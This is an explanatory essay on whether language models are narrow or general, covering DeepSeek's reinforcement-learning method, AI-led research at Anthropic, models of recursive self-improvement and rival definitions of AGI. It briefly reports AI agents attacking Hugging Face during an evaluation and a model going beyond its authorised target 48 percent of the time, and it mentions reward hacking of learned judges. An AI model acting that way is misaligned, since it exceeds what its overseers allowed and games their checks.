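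The last example on the list treats text processing as one task, which makes a language model narrow by definition. The same reasoning would give an office worker who does everything by email only one skill. People use text to translate, prove theorems, write programs, draft contracts and diagnose diseases, and diagnosis is a separate item on the same list.

Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't determine how many things it can do afterwards, so the more common argument, that it only predicts the next token, doesn't show that it is narrow. Suppose a developer trains three identical networks to predict the next token, one on records of chess games, another on weather readings, and a third on a large part of the web. The first two will be narrow and the third will not, because its training data is much broader.

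The training objective does matter in other ways. Brown and colleagues pointed out that it gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. They also thought that useful assistants might need to pursue goals rather than make predictions, and that prediction alone would probably reach a limit. They suggested adding images, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or with goals learned from people. ChatGPT's developers fine-tuned it using human judgments, so by late 2022 "it only predicts text" no longer fully described how the best-known language model was trained. The limits of prediction are good reasons to doubt a model's reliability and autonomy, but they do not make the model narrow.

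Scott Alexander rejected the distinction between narrow and general AI in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), calling it "a spook" that confuses people who take it too literally. He thought they mixed up a learning algorithm with what it produces. A formula for parole decisions will never play chess, but the algorithm that learned Go could also learn chess. He expected such algorithms to become gradually more general, from one game to any game, then to writing and art, then to whole careers.

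This works well for AlphaZero, whose learning method was broader than any of its trained networks. GPT-3 is a harder case, because the trained network is itself broad and takes on new tasks without further training. It also did not follow the order on Alexander's list, since it learned to write essays without first learning to play video games. Generality may well be a matter of degree, but systems do not have to acquire it in a fixed order.

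People on the other side of the dispute think breadth is enough. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. In one experiment, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably, and it suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Other researchers could not repeat the experiments exactly because OpenAI had not released that version. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

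Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, went further that October in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, because they could handle almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow instructions for new tasks. They accepted that the models had many flaws.

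Some of those flaws concern reliability. Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave 88 as the answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92. One such mistake is minor, but longer tasks give more chances for error. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane mention that in May 2025 American libraries received requests for books that did not exist, after newspapers printed summer reading lists with titles an AI had made up.

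Models of this period also stopped learning when their training ended. GPT-3 could use information in its prompt, which held about 1,400 words, but didn't retain it afterward, so users had to repeat the same explanation every time. Longer prompts and stored notes can partly make up for this. Still, Bubeck and colleagues adopted a definition of intelligence that includes learning from experience, and they listed the lack of such learning among GPT-4's limitations.

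Only some definitions of AGI require physical tasks. A language model can't attempt the coffee test without a robot, and Gato and RoboCat were far from passing it. Most definitions require only cognitive tasks, so under them a system could fail the coffee test and still be AGI, just as a person can be paralyzed without being less intelligent.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that these models were general in breadth, but anyone who defines AGI as matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks could reasonably say that the models of 2023 fell short.

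Bostrom and Yudkowsky had foreseen that designers would be unable to list the right behaviour for every situation, and breadth alone was enough to cause this problem. GPT-3 already had it, though the model was far from superintelligent and did nothing until prompted. OpenAI could not check its behaviour task by task, because nobody had a complete list of the tasks it could do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* records a remark by one participant in a discussion of GPT-3 that training such a model requires teams to keep probing it for bias, misuse and other problems.

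## Reinforcement learning on language models, and AI that helps build AI, 2024 to 2026

When Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, they suspected that text prediction would reach a limit and suggested reinforcement learning as one way past it. Developers first used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, with rewards based on human judgments. From 2024 they also used it to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. Unlike DQN, which started with random settings, these models had already learned from a large part of the web before reinforcement learning began.

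### Sixteen answers to one question

OpenAI published little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a network of 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly in Chinese and English. It then trained this base model by reward alone, without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The training repeats five steps:

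1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a competition maths problem, and an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. It writes 16 separate responses. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program checks each response. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns some reward for using the required format.
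4. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
5. Training makes the tokens in above-average responses more probable and those in below-average responses less probable. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

The comparison in the fourth step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, ignoring the reward for format. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

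DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this with 32 questions in each, generating about 5.3 million responses in total. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7 percent. The responses also grew much longer. R1-Zero increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches when one failed, though DeepSeek hadn't directly trained it to do so.

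R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of good examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) puts the number of examples in the main imitation stage at about 800,000.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Later models use tools routinely and work on much longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a measurement of its model Claude Mythos Preview by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the tasks the model completes about half the time would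 take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It could not measure much beyond that without new tasks.

### Sharpening or widening

Reinforcement learning would make a model broadly capable if rewarding it for mathematics made it better at everything. DeepSeek's scores at successive training stages give some evidence on whether this happens.

| Test | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
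| AIME 2024 | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Programming contests (percentile among human entrants) | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| Repairing real software | 43% | 46% | 49% |
| Following precise instructions | 47% | 78% | 83% |
| Open requests (AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won) | 25% | 62% | 88% |

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for reasoning tasks, did badly on open-ended requests. In a later training stage, DeepSeek again rewarded only reasoning, and the score on AIME rose from 59 to 74 percent, while the score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, rose only from 50 to 56. The large gain on open-ended requests came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness. In these results, training mostly improved performance on the kinds of tasks that were rewarded.

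Researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning gives a model reasoning ability that the base model lacked. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several families of models before and after training with checkable rewards. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when k was small, but fewer when k was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the paper concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve.

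An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts but never solves B, because it has stopped trying the unusual approach that B requires. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent. But if each problem gets 100 attempts and one success is enough, the base model averages about 93 percent and the trained model 50 percent.

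Pass@k is a weaker measure at large k because lucky guesses start to count. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 63 percent of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. This matters less for programming, where lucky guesses don't pass a good set of tests. A model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts is also not much use unless the user can tell which attempt is correct.

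*ProRL*, a May 2025 paper from Nvidia, had a more favourable result. It reported that a small model, trained for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks, solved some problems that its starting model failed however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that this training can take a model beyond its base, using a curriculum, which means choosing the order or difficulty of the problems. This might help because, under DeepSeek's formula, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, so its trainers need problems that it sometimes solves. Once it solves those reliably, it may be able to solve some harder ones.

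Sharpening can therefore produce new abilities over many rounds, as it did when AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess. But there is still limited evidence that this happens in language models, and most of R1's gain probably came from what the base model had already learned. DeepSeek says that its base model was trained on a lot of mathematical and programming text, including reasoning written out step by step. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

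The 2025 study found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, can give the weaker model new patterns of reasoning. This does not show how the strongest model could improve.

### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), who had both worked on "Reward is enough", argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems would soon learn mainly from their own experience. They credited human data with giving language models "a sweeping level of generality", but thought that imitation alone could not take a system past what people already know. They also thought useful human data was running out.

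Silver and Sutton's account of the history is fairly close to what happened to agents like DQN and AlphaZero. Those agents succeeded in simulators, where the problem was closed and the reward was precise, but their success never extended to open-ended problems. Training on human text was a way to get breadth, so researchers largely abandoned learning from experience. In Silver and Sutton's view, this shift "has thrown out the baby with the bathwater", because AlphaZero had discovered strategies that no human had taught it, and a system that imitates humans could not do the same.

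They proposed agents that learn continuously for months or years, act in the world through computers and instruments, and receive rewards from the consequences of their actions. In one example, an agent suggests a cake recipe. If an expert judged the recipe only by reading it, the agent would never find a good recipe that the expert underrates. It would do better to learn from whether people who ate the cake liked it. For vaguer goals, such as improving a user's fitness, the system could combine measurements like heart rate and hours of sleep, then adjust the combination based on the user's feedback.

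Silver and Sutton's best existing example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, which a proof-checking program could verify. Most areas of life have no such checker. A drug trial can take years, and they suggested that the time needed for physical experiments might slow AI self-improvement.

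Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models are the wrong place to start. In his view, they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. He also argued that they have no goal in the world, and therefore no basis for judging whether one response is better than another. Unlike animals, he said, they don't learn during ordinary use.

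Patel replied that imitation and reward can work together, because imitation makes a model good enough to earn its first rewards. R1-Zero supports this, since its base model already solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems. The model also had a goal and a standard of correctness during its later training, at least for questions with known answers. Sutton considered mathematics a special case, because someone can work out a proof without learning anything about how the world behaves.

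Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so of birth, which is too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution supplied most of the ability, and Karpathy thought of pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that a learner should start from scratch, but Sutton's complaint that these models don't learn on the job still applies to R1, whose parameters stay fixed once its training ends.

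Safety is also disputed. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that people would have fewer chances to intervene with long-running agents, but hoped that developers could correct a bad reward by trial and error before it did serious damage. Deniz, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, agrees that agents will learn from long streams of interaction but replies that misleading feedback could make the objective worse, in which case an agent that keeps learning may get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

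Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try the stronger version of the idea. According to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company is building a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin wrote for Sequoia, an investor in the company, so their page is good evidence of the plan but not of how likely it is to succeed.

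### How much of the earlier expectation came true

People who expected the first general system to be an agent trained on rewards were mostly wrong about what would make it general. GPT-3 could already do many kinds of tasks without any reward training, and R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for reasoning, was in some ways a worse generalist than the finished R1.

Early AI safety writers were right that reward could take a system well past what it would do by imitation. Reinforcement learning was also a practical way to train language models to carry out long tasks, so it added more to their level of capability and autonomy than to their breadth.

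LeCun's cake analogy looks rather good in retrospect. R1-Zero could write over 30,000 tokens and get a single grade of right or wrong. Without pretraining, a network with random settings would get all 16 answers wrong on practically every question and learn nothing. OpenAI's Universe agents had the same difficulty with booking flights. But reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's analogy, can raise a mathematics score from 16 percent to 78, so it seems to contribute more than the analogy suggests.

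None of this refutes "Reward is enough", which set no time limit. Success by Ineffable Intelligence could be strong evidence for the paper's claim, but failure would be weaker evidence against it.

The safety research of that period has also lasted fairly well. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning, because such a judge is open to reward hacking. It had no simple way to check helpfulness, so it used such a judge there, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Safe exploration mattered less for R1 than for a cleaning robot, since a wrong answer to a maths problem harms nobody, but it matters again when developers train agents on live computers.

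### How much of AI research Claude does

Good and most later writers expected a very capable machine to come first and then design better ones. Urban favoured a route in which self-improvement began earlier, with a computer that researches AI and rewrites itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The estimate uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

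Anthropic rated 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time.

Anthropic produced these figures about its own product and calls the index a prototype. It examined internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. The rise from February to August is too large for modest errors to erase, but an outsider cannot tell whether the true figure is 15 percent or 35 percent.

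The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead doubled the speed of 90 percent of the work, the job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call the rule behind these calculations Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

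Other estimates of the speed-up are mostly modest, though they concern different models and different kinds of work:

- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guessed with low confidence that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, and suspected that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.
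- Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, judged in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.
- METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By August, according to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions to a project in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up.
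- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to a second-hand summary by Globaia, an educational website, METR found roughly twice the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. This newer finding appears to conflict with the system card, but the restriction to well-specified tasks may explain much of the difference. A model could improve very quickly at tasks with a clear score while its general usefulness improved at about the old rate.

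OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely heavily on AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. However, this spending is weak evidence of how much research OpenAI produces.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even a large speed-up might happen only once. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to help produce the next one strongly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. AI progress sustains its own acceleration, with no increase in human researchers or computing power, if

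direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The direct effect measures how better algorithms change the rate of further discovery without help from AI. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows down. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.8 rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

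Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself, using Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, enough to double productivity over five points. They put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 percent per point, which would raise productivity by about half over five points. So the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

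The estimate relies on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and it leaves out the feedback loop in which better models earn money that pays for more chips. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Their model also shows that an intelligence explosion need not follow once a machine can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Improvements become harder to find, and research might also have to wait for something AI could not supply. For example, experiments on large models require a lot of computing power, and even an AI that was a brilliant researcher would have to wait for the results.

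Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research, which they call narrow, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into AI research for progress to accelerate. AI could therefore improve faster at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, than at work that is harder to check. The acceleration might also stop early. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost.

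*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. It adapts the reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound over later development cycles, and when it is below 1, they fade. In this model, the number need not cross 1 at any particular level of AI ability, and it can cross before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be rapid without the number exceeding 1.

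Judging by these models, human-level generality seems to be the wrong thing to wait for. The history so far partly supports this. Claude was already broad when it began to lead AI research, so a general-purpose system came before substantial AI help with AI research, as the early writers had expected. But that help came gradually, while people were still disputing whether any system matched humans in all domains. In 1951, Good set the threshold at a machine that could do its own programming. If writing most of Anthropic's code counts as passing that threshold, it was too low.

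The gradual change also causes a problem for safety rules that depend on a clear threshold. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that the overall argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also doubted the report's evidence from staff surveys, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

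## New definitions of AGI and the dispute over whether it has arrived, 2018 to 2026

Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5 rates how much of one kind of work AI does. From 2018 on, researchers proposed measures for AI as a whole, and several allow a system to be partly general. The measures differ so much that in 2026 people could agree on what a model had done and still disagree on whether it was AGI.

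### Paid work and new skills

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires a system to combine breadth, high performance and autonomy. A chatbot that gave better legal advice than any lawyer, but only when asked, would not qualify. The standard is also higher than that of Nilsson's employment test, because a system has to do the work better than people, not just well enough to replace them.

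Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions of AGI in *Position* (2023). They liked that the definition in OpenAI's charter ignores how a system works internally, but noted that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A machine also produces economic value only when people use it, so a law against automated accountants could keep a machine from counting as AGI without making it any less capable. They preferred to judge a system by what it can do.

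Morris and colleagues also discussed two newer proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wanted AGI to be as resourceful and reliable as a person. His five suggested tasks included understanding a film, cooking in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues warned that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

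François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much it practised, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. If two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they would get the same score on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent. DQN's Atari results look much worse by this standard, because it practised each game for about 450 times as long as the human tester.

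Chollet turned the idea into the ARC-AGI tests. In the early versions, a system sees a few examples of a pattern and must apply it to a new case. People find these puzzles easy, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the private set.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, who included Shane Legg, replaced the two categories with a grid. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows rank systems by how their performance compares with people's. Above the lowest level, the comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill.

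| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | The median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | The top 10 percent | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | The top 1 percent | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

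Morris and colleagues put Stockfish and AlphaFold in the same category because each outperforms every person at a single task. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise its rating. ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but they placed it at the lower Emerging level overall.

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to place. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported results, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4 percent on the AutomationBench benchmark. Competent AGI seems a reasonable guess. To confirm it, someone would have to show that Astra matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to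 ask for help. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many a system must pass.

The grid solves one problem with Urban's three labels by allowing for a system that is broad without being good at everything. The labels still appeal to people who want a fixed order of stages, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) adds another stage between narrow and general AI.

Morris and colleagues treated autonomy separately from ability, with six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use a very capable system as a tool. Morris and colleagues expected the most extreme risks at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of AGI. They thought harm at levels below Expert would more likely come from what people did with AI.

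This prediction already looks doubtful. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Few people would have called Sol an Expert AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra never did so, although the company was testing its own product.

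### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It based this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model from a century of psychological research into which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper's 33 authors included Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is much more worried about advanced AI than most of his colleagues.

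"A Definition of AGI" (2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
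| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". Such a profile would be very unusual in a person, but uneven ability is normal in language models. This unevenness can also matter for safety. Morris and colleagues gave the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

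The total hides much of this unevenness. A system with full marks for everything except forming new memories, where it got zero, would score 90, which sounds very close to AGI. Yet it might start every working day with no memory of the one before. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) includes a stricter score, the highest mark that a system reaches on nearly all of its tasks. If "nearly all" means 95 percent and the ten abilities count equally, the same system scores 0, because it fails a tenth of the test. The average is useful for tracking progress, but the stricter score is better for deciding whether to let a system work unsupervised.

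The equal weights are also debatable. Speed at simple tasks, such as moving a pointer, counts for as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they don't claim that the total predicts how much work AI will automate. A well-educated adult can't do most specialised jobs, so an AI could score 100 and still fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. A different AI could meet that definition but lose points for reacting slowly.

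### Are people general?

Some researchers would rather abandon AGI as a goal than define it better. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, so it makes no sense to call human-level AI "general". Yann LeCun, who gave the cake lecture in 2016, is a co-author.

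Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. People think of themselves as general because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do. Evolution made people good at a small range of tasks that mattered for survival.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that a brain, like a computer, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

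Hassabis is right that nobody needs to be good at everything to count as general. But his appeal to unlimited resources would make a laptop count as general too, because with unlimited time and memory it could also compute anything computable. It is more useful to compare what different systems can learn with realistic amounts of practice, which is close to what both Chollet and Goldfeder's group want to measure.

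### The no-free-lunch argument

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no single method is best for every problem, because across all possible problems, a method's advantage on some is balanced by a disadvantage on others.

A small example shows why. There are 16 possible sequences of four binary digits. A program sees the first three digits and guesses the fourth. Each opening, such as 1, 1, 1, continues with 0 in one of the 16 sequences and with 1 in another, so every guessing rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences. The sensible rule of guessing that a pattern will continue does no better than guessing that it will break.

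The argument's weakness is that it counts all possible problems equally, and most of them have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, which is why the sensible rule works. Legg and Hutter's measure reflects this by giving simple environments more weight. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable task, but OpenAI's charter, DeepMind's levels and the score out of 100 don't require one.

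Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on limited resources. If two systems have the same resources, the one that uses them all on protein folding should fold proteins better than the one that also learns to fold laundry. Gato, for example, played Atari worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. And even when a specialist is better, a generalist can be good enough, as a family doctor can be despite knowing less about hearts than a cardiologist.

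Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. It means AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. This is an odd way to give up on generality, because "any task humans can do" is broader than most definitions of AGI. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning speed too, since no learner can be the fastest at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only useful tasks, but people who defend AGI can do the same. The proposal also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

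### General at what?

Majumdar makes the more careful criticism that nobody can say how general a system is without saying which tasks count. In the paper's notation, the generality of a system A is

G(A) = expected performance of A on a task drawn from μ, within the budget B,

where μ (mu) says how likely each task is and B limits the system's time, memory, computing power and practice. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.2 on physical ones. In an office where 95 percent of the tasks are written, its generality is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. In a house where only 30 percent are written, it is 0.41. The system is the same in both places.

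Leike and Hutter had found much the same problem with universal intelligence, where the reference machine determines the weights. Majumdar adds that a very small change in the mix of tasks can push a system below the threshold for AGI. This is true of any pass mark, but it is a good reason to distrust a claim that depends on a system scoring just above the threshold.

Majumdar also proves that no program can reliably certify, for every system, whether it is AGI, and that the same limit applies to a system's judgment of itself. This matters less in practice, because nearly every interesting question about what programs do has the same limit, and engineers deal with it by testing.

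Some of the disagreement may be about values. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are ideas in politics, art and morality that people use to judge things as well as describe them, so more evidence doesn't settle disputes about them. If one person thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to learn and another thinks it is mainly the ability to do useful work, they may never agree about a machine that does one much better than the other.

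To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several definitions. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of capability, human mental abilities and efficient learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was too little evidence about how much human labour the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones scored the claim alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another judge might reach different results for the models of 2026.

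Morris and colleagues think measurement is useful despite such disagreement. They want a common scale so that people can compare models and regulators have clear criteria. This seems right but incomplete. People measure age even though they disagree about when someone is really grown up. But Aguilera Briones has a good point about who chooses the scale, since a company that gains from announcing AGI has a reason to prefer a definition it already meets.

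### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a much harder version of his test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

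The low scores were partly a result of the formula, which for each level is

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person takes 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without penalty, but trying things at random lowers its score.

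A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what information it keeps from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. Sol scored 38.3 percent with these settings.

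In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software that contains knowledge about the test is not. He cares about the difference because the people who write such software can supply most of the intelligence, as they did in an earlier experiment. With a harness written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

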